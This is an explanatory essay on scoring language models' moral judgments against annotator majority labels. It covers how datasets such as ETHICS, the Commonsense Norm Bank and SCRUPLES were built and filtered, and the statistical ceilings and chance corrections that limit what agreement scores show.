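# Agreement with annotator majority labels as a measure of moral competence

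## What does it mean to score a model against a moral majority?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely give moral verdicts. People ask them whether to report a colleague or cut off a parent, and companies let them take actions in software that can do harm. Researchers who want to know how well a model judges right and wrong often gather short descriptions of things people do, collect human verdicts on them, ask the model the same questions, and count how often the answers match.

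*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality, and set the pattern for scoring models against reference answers. This kind of scoring has since become normal. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 52 compared models' judgments with some reference standard, though some of these used the judgments of experts rather than a crowd's majority.

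### One item from start to finish

Suppose a researcher writes this scenario: "My neighbour was in hospital and I had promised to water her plants. I forgot, and they died. When she came home I told her the heatwave had killed them." The researcher then asks whether the narrator did something morally wrong, and allows two answers. The scenario and question together are one *item*.

Five *annotators*, people who give verdicts on scenarios for a dataset, read the item for a small fee. Most annotators are crowdworkers paid through a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, but some are members of online forums who vote on other people's disputes. Four of the five choose "wrong" and one chooses "not wrong", so the researcher stores "wrong" as the item's single correct answer, the *majority label*.

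Now the model gets the same scenario and the same question. It returns "wrong", which matches the label, and earns one point. "Not wrong" would have earned nothing. The researcher repeats this for every item and divides the points by the number of items, which gives the *agreement score*. With $y_i$ for the majority label of item $i$ and $m_i$ for the model's verdict on it, the score over $N$ items is

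$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[m_i = y_i],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The majority label omits the annotators' reasons and the size of the majority. Perhaps the fifth annotator thought the fib spared a convalescent woman some grief, while two of the other four objected to the lie, one to the broken promise, and one to the neglect of the plants. The label would have been the same had they split three to two. A model gets full credit for answering "wrong", even if it does so only because the word "promised" often appears near blame in its training text. It gets no credit for "not wrong", although one annotator in five would agree.

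In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) drew 500 items from ETHICS and had three annotators, out of a pool of five, judge each one afresh. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on between 88.3 and 88.9 per cent of the items. Every item had two possible answers, so the baseline from random guessing is about 50 per cent. The best and worst of the three models differ by roughly three items, too few to rank them by. Machidon and colleagues use the majority label as a "pragmatic comparison point" and decline to treat it as moral truth, though some others who report such scores are less careful.

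### From a score to a claim

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) describes a *benchmark* as a dataset together with a metric for measuring how well a model performs a specific task. People rarely care about the task for its own sake, so *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds a third element, the phenomenon that the task and metric together stand for. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

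In a moral benchmark of the kind described above, the task is to give verdicts and the metric is the agreement score. It is less clear what phenomenon the score is meant to measure. In their abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues describe ETHICS as a way to assess a model's knowledge of basic moral concepts, report on models' ability to predict basic human ethical judgments, and call the work a stepping stone toward AI that is aligned with human values. (*Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems adhere to human norms, values or intentions.) Knowing a moral concept, predicting a judgment and having the right values are different things, and the score directly measures only the prediction. Inferring moral knowledge from it requires further argument, and inferring alignment requires even more.

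Such an argument has to establish *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't check a questionnaire against a trait like personality because they can't observe the trait directly. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4 per cent of the articles presented any evidence for their benchmark's construct validity. Most articles defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers singled out alignment benchmarks as often having this problem.

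Moral benchmarks have a further difficulty that GSM8K does not, which is that the answer key itself is open to dispute. Someone who doubts that word problems measure reasoning can still agree about which answers are correct. LaCroix and Luccioni go as far as to argue that benchmarking ethics is impossible, because it presupposes objectively correct answers that researchers are in no position to supply. They would rather have people ask which values a system reflects and whose they are. Their impossibility claim is broader than it needs to be. A benchmark for *predicting* annotators has a valid answer key, since it is a matter of record that four out of five people said "wrong". The problem arises when someone treats that record as an answer key for ethics.

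### Performance and competence

Much of the recent criticism relies on a distinction between *moral performance*, which is producing acceptable verdicts, and *moral competence*, which is the ability to recognise moral considerations and to judge or act because of them. The classic illustration is the shopkeeper in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork* (1785), who gives every customer the right change, but only because a reputation for cheating would hurt his business. His performance is flawless, but his honesty depends on the risk of being caught, so someone who knew his reasons would not trust him unsupervised.

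People want to infer competence from performance because a dataset holds a finite number of items, while a model that advises patients or runs errands will meet situations that nobody wrote down. In a *Nature* paper described by UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and other universities argue that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will keep performing reliably at scale. One would want such evidence before letting a model decide, for example, who gets a donated organ. A test of competence would therefore be far more useful than a test of performance, but it is also far harder to build, and the agreement score is already available and takes little effort to produce.

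*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of reading human traits into these systems, observes that we often invoke competence to explain people's performance. This is reasonable, because a person has few ways to give sensible verdicts on several hundred varied cases without understanding them. But as May puts it in UAB Reporter, "You can perform well but not understand." A language model can do this by drawing on its training text, which contains an enormous number of human verdicts, quite possibly including the test items and the commentary on them.

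In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish two tasks. The first is to predict what share of a group would return each possible verdict on a moral question, written $P(j \mid q, \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the group, $q$ the question and $j$ a verdict. The second is to produce a judgment with a justification that validly derives it from the principles of some moral theory, applied to the morally relevant features of the case. Success at either task does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a clerk who has watched one judge for twenty years may predict her sentences very well but be unable to argue a case. Kierans and colleagues call it a failure of construct validity when researchers test for prediction and report the result as skill in applying principles. The agreement score demands even less than their prediction task, since a model needs only the most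 probable verdict on each item and can be quite wrong about how the rest of the group divides.

The word "competence" has its own problems. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Kant's shopkeeper, who treats customers fairly out of self-interest, would meet that definition. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the philosophy research group MINT Lab, criticizes benchmarks for measuring moral competence in different ways and therefore reaching different conclusions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats it as an open question whether the term applies to language models at all, and recommends studying their outputs separately from that question. One can follow this advice and still use the distinction, because an experimenter can observe from the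 outputs whether a verdict changes when the moral considerations change and stays the same when they don't.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs, one of them monitoring an industrial site where a chemical leak develops. They wrote five versions of each scenario that differed in wording but in no morally relevant fact. Rewording alone could change the rate at which a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. These scenarios were dilemmas with two defensible options, so the result does not carry over directly to clear-cut items like the dead plants, where wording has less room to change the answer. But indecision is a poor explanation for a swing of that size, because a model that was merely undecided would take the action about half the time under every wording.

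A benchmark score can understate what a model is able to recognise, as well as overstate it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) revisited a benchmark in which philosophers had written checklists of the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Three leading models scored between 68 and 72 per cent against the checklists when they wrote free-form analyses. When the same models were asked to write checklists, as the philosophers had, their lists captured 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included. It is less clear how much this shows about competence. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured 86 per cent, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that listing relevant considerations is fairly easy for these systems. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from the more advanced work of weighing them and reaching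 a recommendation.

### What a label might record

Even a model that tracked the annotators perfectly would leave a question about the annotators. When four people click "wrong", what are they reporting?

Annotators might be reporting *convention*, what their group treats as normal or expected behaviour. They might be giving a *stated opinion*, the moral verdict a person gives when asked, without further reflection. Or the label might capture a *reflective value*, a judgment they would still hold after fuller information, reasoning and comparison with their other judgments. On the item about the plants, all three probably coincide, because people frown on lying to a neighbour to cover one's own neglect, most will say they personally disapprove, and it is hard to think of a fact that would change their minds.

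Another item might read, "I bought a chicken at the supermarket and roasted it for my family." This is ordinary in the United States, and an annotator who answers by what is normal will click "not wrong". Opinion is less settled. Faunalytics' *Public Opinion On Animal Farming*, a summary of a 2017 survey, reports that about half of US respondents wanted an end to slaughterhouses. Later polling found lower support, and 97.5 per cent of the 2017 respondents called diet a personal choice, so it is hard to infer how they would judge the roast chicken. Some might answer "wrong" if the question were plainly about their own view. It is even harder to know what they would think on reflection. In the same survey, 75.4 per cent believed that the animals they ate had been "treated humanely", and the researchers suspected that many either did not know how farms treat animals or preferred not to accept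 it. A verdict based on that belief might or might not survive a visit to a broiler shed. A stored label of "not wrong" does not record whether the annotator was reporting a norm or a personal view, or whether that view would survive reflection.

The gap between convention and opinion can be wide. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that the vast majority of young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but substantially underestimated how many other men like them did too. Such a man may well give a different answer when asked what people around him accept than when asked what he thinks. Learning the true level of support made the men more willing to help their wives look for jobs.

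Convention, opinion and reflective value are all facts about people, but a reader may want to know what is right or wrong. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that researchers who use people's answers to moral dilemmas as a benchmark often think they are measuring ethical facts when they are measuring sociological ones. An anti-realist, someone who holds that there are no objective moral facts, can reply that social acceptability is then the closest thing there is to measure. The paper grants this but calls it beside the point, because its objection is to presenting sociological findings as ethical ones.

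If a model matches the majority label on 95 items out of 100, it can evidently predict which verdict most annotators gave on items of that sort. People who cite such scores usually also want to know whether the model sees what the annotators saw in the dead plants and the lie, and whether it would avoid lying itself. Some also bring the scores into debates about alignment, including debates over the old argument that human values are too complex for anyone to specify to a machine. What can they conclude from a high score?

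## How are the scenarios and majority labels produced?

What we can conclude from a high score depends first on which items are in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS in spring 2020, and later teams have copied their procedure or reused their items, so this section describes that procedure from the start.

### Writing and checking the items in ETHICS

In the example of the dead plants, a researcher wrote the scenario and the annotators supplied the verdict. For most of ETHICS, crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk who had passed a qualification test wrote scenarios to fit a verdict. For the part of the dataset on everyday or "commonsense" morality, each worker described a narrator doing something clearly wrong, and then one doing something not clearly wrong. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those with too much disagreement. The majority label therefore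 usually matches the verdict the writer intended. The two labels are also uneven in scope, because "not wrong" covers everything short of clearly wrong, which can include acts many people would find a little shabby.

Where possible, the two scenarios had to be nearly identical in wording. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards the elevator. He holds the door with his foot in one scenario and presses the button that closes it in the other. For several parts of the dataset, the researchers enforced this similarity using edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Such *contrast pairs* make it harder for a model to score well by reacting to the topic, since both scenarios share it. The instructions for scenarios about character traits also told workers to avoid giveaway words, such as "brag" in a scenario about arrogance.

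Each part of ETHICS had its own kind of material and its own rule for what to keep:

| Part | What workers wrote | Rule for keeping an item |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality (short scenarios) | A clearly wrong act and a similar one that is not clearly wrong | At least 4 of 5 relabellers agree |
| Justice | Reasonable and unreasonable grounds for treating someone differently, or for deserving something | At least 4 of 5 agree |
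| Deontology (duties) | Good and bad excuses for refusing a request, or real and spurious duties of a role | At least 4 of 5 agree |
| Virtue ethics | Similar scenarios that show different character traits | All 3 relabellers agree on the trait |
| Utilitarianism | Scenarios ranked by how pleasant they are for the person involved | A majority of 7 agree with every neighbouring comparison in the set |

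The commonsense part is the only one in which the model judges directly whether somebody acted wrongly. A typical item in the deontology part pairs a request to walk the dog with the reply that the dog had a walk half an hour ago, and the model must decide whether the reply is a reasonable excuse. In the utilitarianism part, the model must pick the more pleasant of two experiences, which a person could do perfectly without having any moral views.

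About 11,000 of the 21,000 commonsense scenarios are longer posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, labelled "clearly in the wrong", an unemployed engineer leaves home every morning to sit in a public library so that family and friends will think he has a job. The researchers counted each comment with a clear verdict as a vote, added its upvotes, and kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent of them agreed. They also removed highly sexual or political posts, and avoided asking the paid workers about divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

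The forum rule is much stricter than the rule for short scenarios. Suppose a share $q$ of all eligible workers would call an act wrong. If the researchers draw five of them at random, the chance that at least four give the same verdict is

$$q^5 + 5q^4(1-q) + (1-q)^5 + 5(1-q)^4 q.$$

An item about an act that 95 per cent of workers condemn has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving this filter. If the act divides workers exactly in half, the chance is still 37.5 per cent. Requiring the four agreeing workers to side with the scenario's writer as well would halve that figure to just under 19 per cent. A forum post that divides its readers in half has practically no chance of reaching 95 per cent agreement over 100 independent votes. Forum votes are not quite independent, since readers see which comments are already popular, but the forum filter is still much stricter. ETHICS probably still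 contains few evenly split short items, because the workers were trying to write clear cases.

### The hard test set

An item can pass these checks and still be easy for a bad reason, such as an unnoticed telltale phrase. To find these items, Hendrycks and colleagues used *adversarial filtering*. They trained two small language models, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, on four-fifths of the candidate items and tested them on the remaining fifth. They did this five times with different splits and recorded each item's average loss, which is high when the models give the correct answer a low probability. The items with the highest losses became the "hard" test set. The ordinary test set came from a sample of the rest, after another round of checks for consensus.

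Scores fell sharply on the hard set. On commonsense morality, RoBERTa-large, one of the strongest models of 2020, matched 90.4 per cent of the labels in the ordinary set and 63.4 per cent in the hard one. BERT-base fell from 86.5 to 48.7 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-3 fell much less, from 73.3 to 66.0 per cent, and scored higher than the others on the hard set. It was given at most a few dozen worked examples and was not fine-tuned on the dataset.

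The hard set consists of items that two small relatives of BERT and RoBERTa got wrong, which helps to explain why BERT and RoBERTa themselves did so badly on it. "Hard" does not mean morally difficult here, since human annotators found the same items clear enough to agree on. Selecting for high loss also tends to pick out mislabelled items, because a model that answers sensibly has a high loss wherever the label is wrong.

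### What filtering does to a score

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out disputed cases because they wanted to test basic moral knowledge. They say in the dataset's documentation that it is meant for everyday ethical understanding, not for dilemmas or scenarios that divide people. This is sensible for a test of basics, because a model that labels kicking a dog as acceptable has missed something, whereas a "wrong" answer about capital punishment might only mean that the model gave the minority's answer. Filtering also lets the researchers assume ordinary circumstances, so they count "I broke into a building" as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

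The price is that the score covers only the cases that are left. Take 1,000 invented candidate items, of which 600 get a near-unanimous verdict from annotators, 250 are contested, and 150 split the annotators evenly. Suppose a model matches the majority on 98 per cent of the near-unanimous items, 75 per cent of the contested ones and 52 per cent of the evenly split ones. Its agreement score on the whole pool is

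$$\frac{600(0.98) + 250(0.75) + 150(0.52)}{1000} = \frac{588 + 187.5 + 78}{1000} \approx 85.4\%.$$

If the researchers keep only the 600 near-unanimous items, the same model scores 98 per cent. A weaker model might do equally well on the near-unanimous and evenly split items but match the majority on only 60 per cent of the contested ones. It would score 81.6 per cent on the whole pool, almost four points lower than the first model. Both would score 98 per cent on the filtered test, so its results would not show the difference between them.

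The filtered score gives no information about the other 400 items, and those may be the ones on which people most want advice.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested separately whether models could recognise disagreement. They set aside about 1,000 forum posts on which between 40 and 60 per cent of voters blamed the poster, and checked whether models were less certain about these than about clear-cut posts. Given one post of each kind, a model that guesses will be less certain about the contentious one half the time. RoBERTa-large was less certain about the contentious post 69 per cent of the time, BERT-large 58 per cent and ALBERT-xxlarge 56 per cent. The models of 2020, including those that did well on the ordinary test, could barely recognise contentious posts. These posts do not count towards the agreement score.

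### The Norm Bank and Delphi

ETHICS was large enough to test a model, but its makers thought it was too small for teaching morality. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) tried to teach a model morality with a larger dataset. They introduced Delphi, a system that takes a short description of a situation and returns a moral verdict, and the Commonsense Norm Bank, the 1.7 million judgments on which they trained it. Delphi's verdicts could depend on context. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The team put a demonstration online, and the public sent it more than four million queries.

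Jiang, Hwang and colleagues assembled the Norm Bank from four existing datasets, according to the 2025 journal version of their paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. About 1.5 million of the judgments come from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb about everyday behaviour. Another 144,000 come from Moral Stories, which contains short narratives with a moral and an immoral action. The rest come from Social Bias Frames, a dataset about offensive posts (28,000), and from the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS (21,000).

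The four datasets had different formats, so the researchers used templates to rewrite everything as queries and answers. For example, they could turn the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a statement for Delphi to agree with, then swap "kind" for "rude" to make one for it to reject. They also turned statements into questions, combined actions with background situations and intentions, and varied the spelling and grammar. Items from ETHICS were labeled only "wrong" or "not wrong", so the researchers took the wording of each verdict from a list they had written.

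As a result, people made fewer separate decisions than the 1.7 million training examples. The labels also come from several different questions. An ETHICS label records whether at least four of five workers confirmed that an act was clearly wrong, while a Social Bias Frames label depends on whether a post had offensive or lewd implications. The Norm Bank turns both into verdicts on an action, rewriting the post as the action of saying or posting it.

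The team built Delphi from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model with extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Norm Bank to give each situation a class (good, bad, or up to the individual) and a verdict of a few words, such as "it's rude". With only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, it reached 86.9 per cent accuracy, and the full set raised this to 93.2 per cent. The base model therefore probably already had much of what Delphi needed.

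People usually quote a figure of 92.8 per cent for Delphi on *held-out* items, which are Norm Bank items that were not used to train it. Jiang and colleagues compare this with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 and 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. These numbers are now dated and need careful interpretation. The introduction to the journal paper describes the 92.8 per cent as a match with crowdworkers' labels. But according to the methods section and the results caption, three new crowdworkers judged whether Delphi's worded answer was plausible for each of 1,000 sampled items. That is closer to an approval rate than to an agreement score, because raters can accept an answer they would not have given. The 93.2 per cent from the experiment on training data suggests that a direct comparison with the labels would have given a similar figure.

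The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker than it looks because Delphi had trained on a huge number of items from the same sources as the test, while GPT-4 was given none. Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its score from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent, above that of the later and much more capable GPT-4 without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training and alignment do not by themselves enable a model to predict human moral judgment fully. That may have been true at the time, but some of GPT-4's 13-point deficit could just as well come from a lack of exposure to the dataset's labelling conventions, such as where its annotators drew the line between a bad act and a matter of personal choice.

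Delphi made strange mistakes despite its high held-out score. The researchers report that it could misjudge unusual queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which hardly any human would get wrong. Crowdworkers who describe everyday life seldom write such sentences, so a test set drawn from their writing contains few of them.

### Do these tests still separate models?

The commonsense part of ETHICS barely separates recent models. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on it, with ten prompts each. With its best prompt, GPT-4.1 matched 96.0 per cent of the labels, Claude Sonnet 4 matched 93.9, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 92.4. GPT-4.1's lead over the others was statistically significant across prompts, so the test can still rank models somewhat. But these best scores are within four points of each other, while a change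 of prompt could lower a single model's score by twenty. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 72.4 per cent when it had to work through an elaborate thought experiment first, although *ProMoral-Bench* ran the most resource-intensive prompts on only 50 to 100 items.

Small models can reach the same range. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes a method for getting verdicts from models that have not been trained as chatbots, without giving them human labels. The method raised the score of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 67 to 96 per cent on the commonsense part, level with GPT-4.1's best result, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 65 to 86 per cent. If a model that small can get 96 per cent, the score is of little use for measuring what a leading model can do.

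Thomas and colleagues combine accuracy on ETHICS with results from two other tests into a Moral Competence Score. They rescale the results of each test so that the worst combination of model and prompt gets 0 and the best gets 1. On ETHICS, this turns Gemini's 92.8 per cent into about 0.86 and GPT-4.1's 96.0 per cent into 1, so a gap of about three percentage points becomes about 0.14 on the new scale. They warn that the combined scores are relative to the models and prompts in the study, and that agreement with labels does not show that a model understands moral principles, though the score's name could lead readers to think it does.

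Models score much lower on other parts of ETHICS. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used 100 items each from justice, deontology, virtue ethics and utilitarianism, and left out commonsense morality. GPT-5 matched 67.4 per cent of the labels, Qwen2.5-72B 59.9 and Llama-3.3-70B 58.4. GPT-5 is unlikely to understand so much less about right and wrong than GPT-4.1, and the two studies used different items and prompts. An ETHICS score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parts it covers.

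The prompts in this study probably also account for some of the spread. Huang and colleagues tested the models on Moral Stories too, where the model picks the more moral of two actions. GPT-5 scored 98.8 per cent, Llama 74.8 and Qwen 49.9, which is about chance. Qwen had scored slightly higher than Llama on the ETHICS items, so its low score here is unlikely to be because it can't tell moral from immoral actions at all. Every model had to answer in four reasoning steps and a fixed data format. In a related experiment with six OpenAI models, average accuracy differed by seven points between that format and free-form answers.

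Scoring rules can also make a test look harder. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) built *JETHICS*, a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 examples, by the same method as ETHICS. Three or four workers checked each example, and items on which they split were excluded. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched 94.3 per cent of the commonsense labels but averaged only 71.3 per cent across the dataset and 44.5 per cent on virtue ethics. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Takeshita and Rzepka give credit on justice, deontology and virtue ethics only when a model labels every item in a related group correctly. If a group has five items and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole group right with probability $p^5$, so a group score of 44.5 per cent corresponds to about 85 per cent on single items.

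JETHICS also contains a real example of what the invented 1,000 items illustrate. Takeshita and Rzepka used a statistic called kappa to measure how much their workers agreed. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.74 for commonsense morality but only 0.18 for the utilitarianism part, where workers judged which of two situations would bring more well-being. After the split items were removed, GPT-4o scored 93.4 per cent on the utilitarianism part, almost the same as on commonsense morality. A reader who saw only those two scores could not tell that the workers had disagreed much more about the utilitarianism questions.

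Some of GPT-4o's remaining errors on the commonsense items were about local custom, and others look like careless reading. Neither kind has much to do with hard moral questions. The model classified as acceptable singing the theme song of a children's cartoon at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, which the Japanese annotators had judged unacceptable. It also classified as wrong going shopping in midsummer *without* leaving a child in the car.

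All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released stronger ones since, so scores on the commonsense tests are probably even closer to the maximum now. Models still have plenty of room to improve on harder material such as SCRUPLES, a set of forum disputes with five possible verdicts. None of the four models that Thomas and colleagues tested on it scored above 65.6 per cent, though some of that shortfall may be due to disagreement among the voters, which no model could overcome.

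## How high can a score go when annotators disagree?

A model that predicted exactly how people's moral verdicts divide on every item could still miss some majority labels, because each label comes from the three or five annotators who happened to take the job, and another group might have voted differently. A dataset with disagreement has a *ceiling*, the highest agreement score that such a model could be expected to get. The ceiling is usually below 100 per cent, and a typical person scores below it.

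### The arithmetic of a split item

Suppose 70 per cent of a population would call an act wrong and 30 per cent would not. A perfect predictor knows these shares but can't know which people a researcher will recruit, so its best answer is "wrong". If the researcher draws three annotators at random, the majority label is "wrong" whenever two or three of them say so, which has probability

$$0.7^3 + 3(0.7^2)(0.3) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

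The predictor matches the label 78.4 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases the researcher happened to recruit two or three people from the minority. With an odd number $n$ of annotators and a share $q$ who would say "wrong", the general formula is

$$M_n(q) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}.$$

The ceiling for a two-verdict dataset is the average, over all items, of $M_n(q)$ or $1 - M_n(q)$, whichever is larger.

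Now take a random person from the same population who is not one of the three annotators and who answers sincerely. There is a 70 per cent chance that this person says "wrong", which matches the label 78.4 per cent of the time, and a 30 per cent chance of "not wrong", which matches it 21.6 per cent of the time:

$$0.7(0.784) + 0.3(0.216) = 0.614.$$

The same calculation works for other panel sizes:

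| Annotators behind the label | Perfect predictor | Random person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% |
| Very many | 100% | 70.0% |

With three annotators, the predictor beats the random person by 17 points because it always gives the common answer, while three people in ten sincerely give the other one. It needs no insight into whether the act is wrong. The people in the minority would lose the same points even if they were right and the majority mistaken.

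Filtering out disputed items widens the gap between the ceiling and a random person's expected score. If an act that 70 per cent of people consider wrong passes the four-out-of-five rule for short items in ETHICS, it has a 94.5 per cent chance of being labelled "wrong". The filter raises the ceiling on such items from 83.7 to 94.5 per cent, but raises a random person's expected score only from 63.5 to 67.8 per cent.

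The ceiling also affects how a middling score should be interpreted. In the earlier invented pool of 1,000 items, on which a model scored 85.4 per cent, suppose that five annotators label each item and that people divide 97 to 3 on the 600 near-unanimous items, 70 to 30 on the 250 contested ones and 50 to 50 on the other 150. The ceiling is then 88.4 per cent, and a random person would score about 81.6 per cent. The model's score is three points below the ceiling and almost four points above a typical person's.

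### SCRUPLES and the BEST estimate

In a real dataset, nobody knows $q$, so researchers must estimate the ceiling from a few votes per item. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) proposed a way to do this in *SCRUPLES* and introduced a dataset with plenty of disagreement.

The larger part of SCRUPLES contains 32,766 anecdotes from the same Reddit forum as the longer posts in ETHICS. Commenters blame the author, the other party, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. Lourie and colleagues counted 626,714 verdicts, with a median of eight per anecdote. They kept divisive posts, which ETHICS had excluded, and stored the full vote counts as well as the most common verdict. In one anecdote, the author kept quiet about a friend who was cheating on his wife. Seven commenters blamed the author and eight blamed the other party, so the label is "other". One changed vote would have reversed it.

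The smaller part contains 10,000 pairs of actions taken from the titles of the posts. For each pair, five crowdworkers said which action was less ethical. All five said that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. On another pair, they split three to two over whether it was less ethical to make a roommate pay for food or to be hurt that a friend had an abortion. The researchers paired the actions at random, so some pairs are probably hard to compare only because the two actions have little to do with each other.

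To estimate the ceiling, Lourie and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows how the whole community would divide on each item but not how the actual voters voted. They call its estimated score BEST, for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus. The calculation starts from a Dirichlet-multinomial model:

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha), \qquad Y_i \sim \text{Multinomial}(\theta_i, N_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ gives the true share of each verdict for item $i$, and $Y_i$ gives the number of votes each verdict received out of $N_i$. The model treats the votes as independent random draws from those shares. The Dirichlet distribution describes which sets of shares are common in the dataset, for example whether most items are lopsided or evenly split. The researchers fit its parameters, $\alpha$, to all the votes.

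For each item, they then combine $\alpha$ with the observed votes to get a new distribution, $\text{Dirichlet}(\alpha + Y_i)$, over the shares that could plausibly have produced those votes. They draw one set of shares from it, let the oracle choose the verdict with the largest share, and score that choice against the stored label. BEST is the average score over thousands of repetitions.

The case of the cheating friend illustrates this. For simplicity, assume there are only two possible verdicts and that every division of opinion is equally likely beforehand. After a vote of seven to eight, there is about a 40 per cent chance that most of the community would take the other side, so the oracle misses the label in about 40 per cent of the draws. After a vote of five to zero, the chance is less than 2 per cent.

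Lourie and colleagues report these results on the test items, using a measure called macro-F1:

| | RoBERTa (2020) | Human | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes | 0.302 | 0.490 | 0.707 |
| Pairs of actions | 0.783 | 0.804 | 0.846 |

The F1 for a verdict combines the share of the model's uses of that verdict that are correct and the share of items with that label that the model finds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average across verdicts, so on the anecdotes "more information", with about 2 per cent of votes, counts as much as "other", with 54 per cent. These figures are therefore not rates of agreement, and 0.707 does not mean that the ceiling on agreement is 70.7 per cent.

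On the anecdotes, the human score is more than 0.2 below BEST. A person loses points for a sincere minority verdict, while the oracle always gives the community's most likely one, so the gap does not show that people judge such disputes badly. The gap is much smaller on the pairs. RoBERTa scored 0.02 below the human score there but about 0.06 below BEST, so treating the human score as the limit would understate how much the model could still improve. On the anecdotes, RoBERTa scored far below both. It is an old model by now, and Lourie and colleagues suspected that it struggled more with following complicated stories than with basic ethical judgments.

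BEST is an estimate that assumes voters judge independently, but forum users can read other comments before they reply. If they follow earlier commenters, the votes look more unanimous than private opinion is, and BEST will probably be too high. In simulations with only three annotators per item, BEST was off by about 1 per cent for accuracy and 3 per cent for macro-F1. The simulations varied the number of votes and the spread of opinion, but not whether voters influence each other. BEST is also not a strict upper limit for macro-F1, because choosing the most likely verdict every time does not always maximise it.

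The RoBERTa in the table also used the Dirichlet-multinomial model, as its final layer. A probability of 0.5 from a standard classifier could reflect either an evenly divided community or uncertainty about which verdict the community agrees on. The modified model instead outputs a positive number for each verdict. The pairs (50, 50) and (0.5, 0.5) both give each verdict an even chance, but the first indicates high confidence that people are split, while the second indicates that most people probably agree, with either verdict equally likely. This change slightly improved RoBERTa's predictions of the vote shares.

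### Correcting for chance

Two annotators can agree often without paying any attention to the items. If each says "wrong" nine times in ten at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time. Kappa, the statistic that Takeshita and Rzepka used for their Japanese annotators, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 88 per cent of items. If both use the two verdicts equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.76. If both say "wrong" nine times in ten, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.33.

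A kappa is hard to interpret without its chance level. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the annotators agreed with one another on 88.1 per cent of final labels, with a kappa of 0.755. The best model matched the majority label on 88.9 per cent of items, with a kappa of 0.857. The raw agreement rates are less than a percentage point apart, but someone who compared only the kappas would conclude that the model agrees with people much better than people agree with each other.

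Rearranging the formula gives the chance level behind each kappa:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}, \qquad \frac{0.881 - 0.755}{1 - 0.755} \approx 0.51, \qquad \frac{0.889 - 0.857}{1 - 0.857} \approx 0.22.$$

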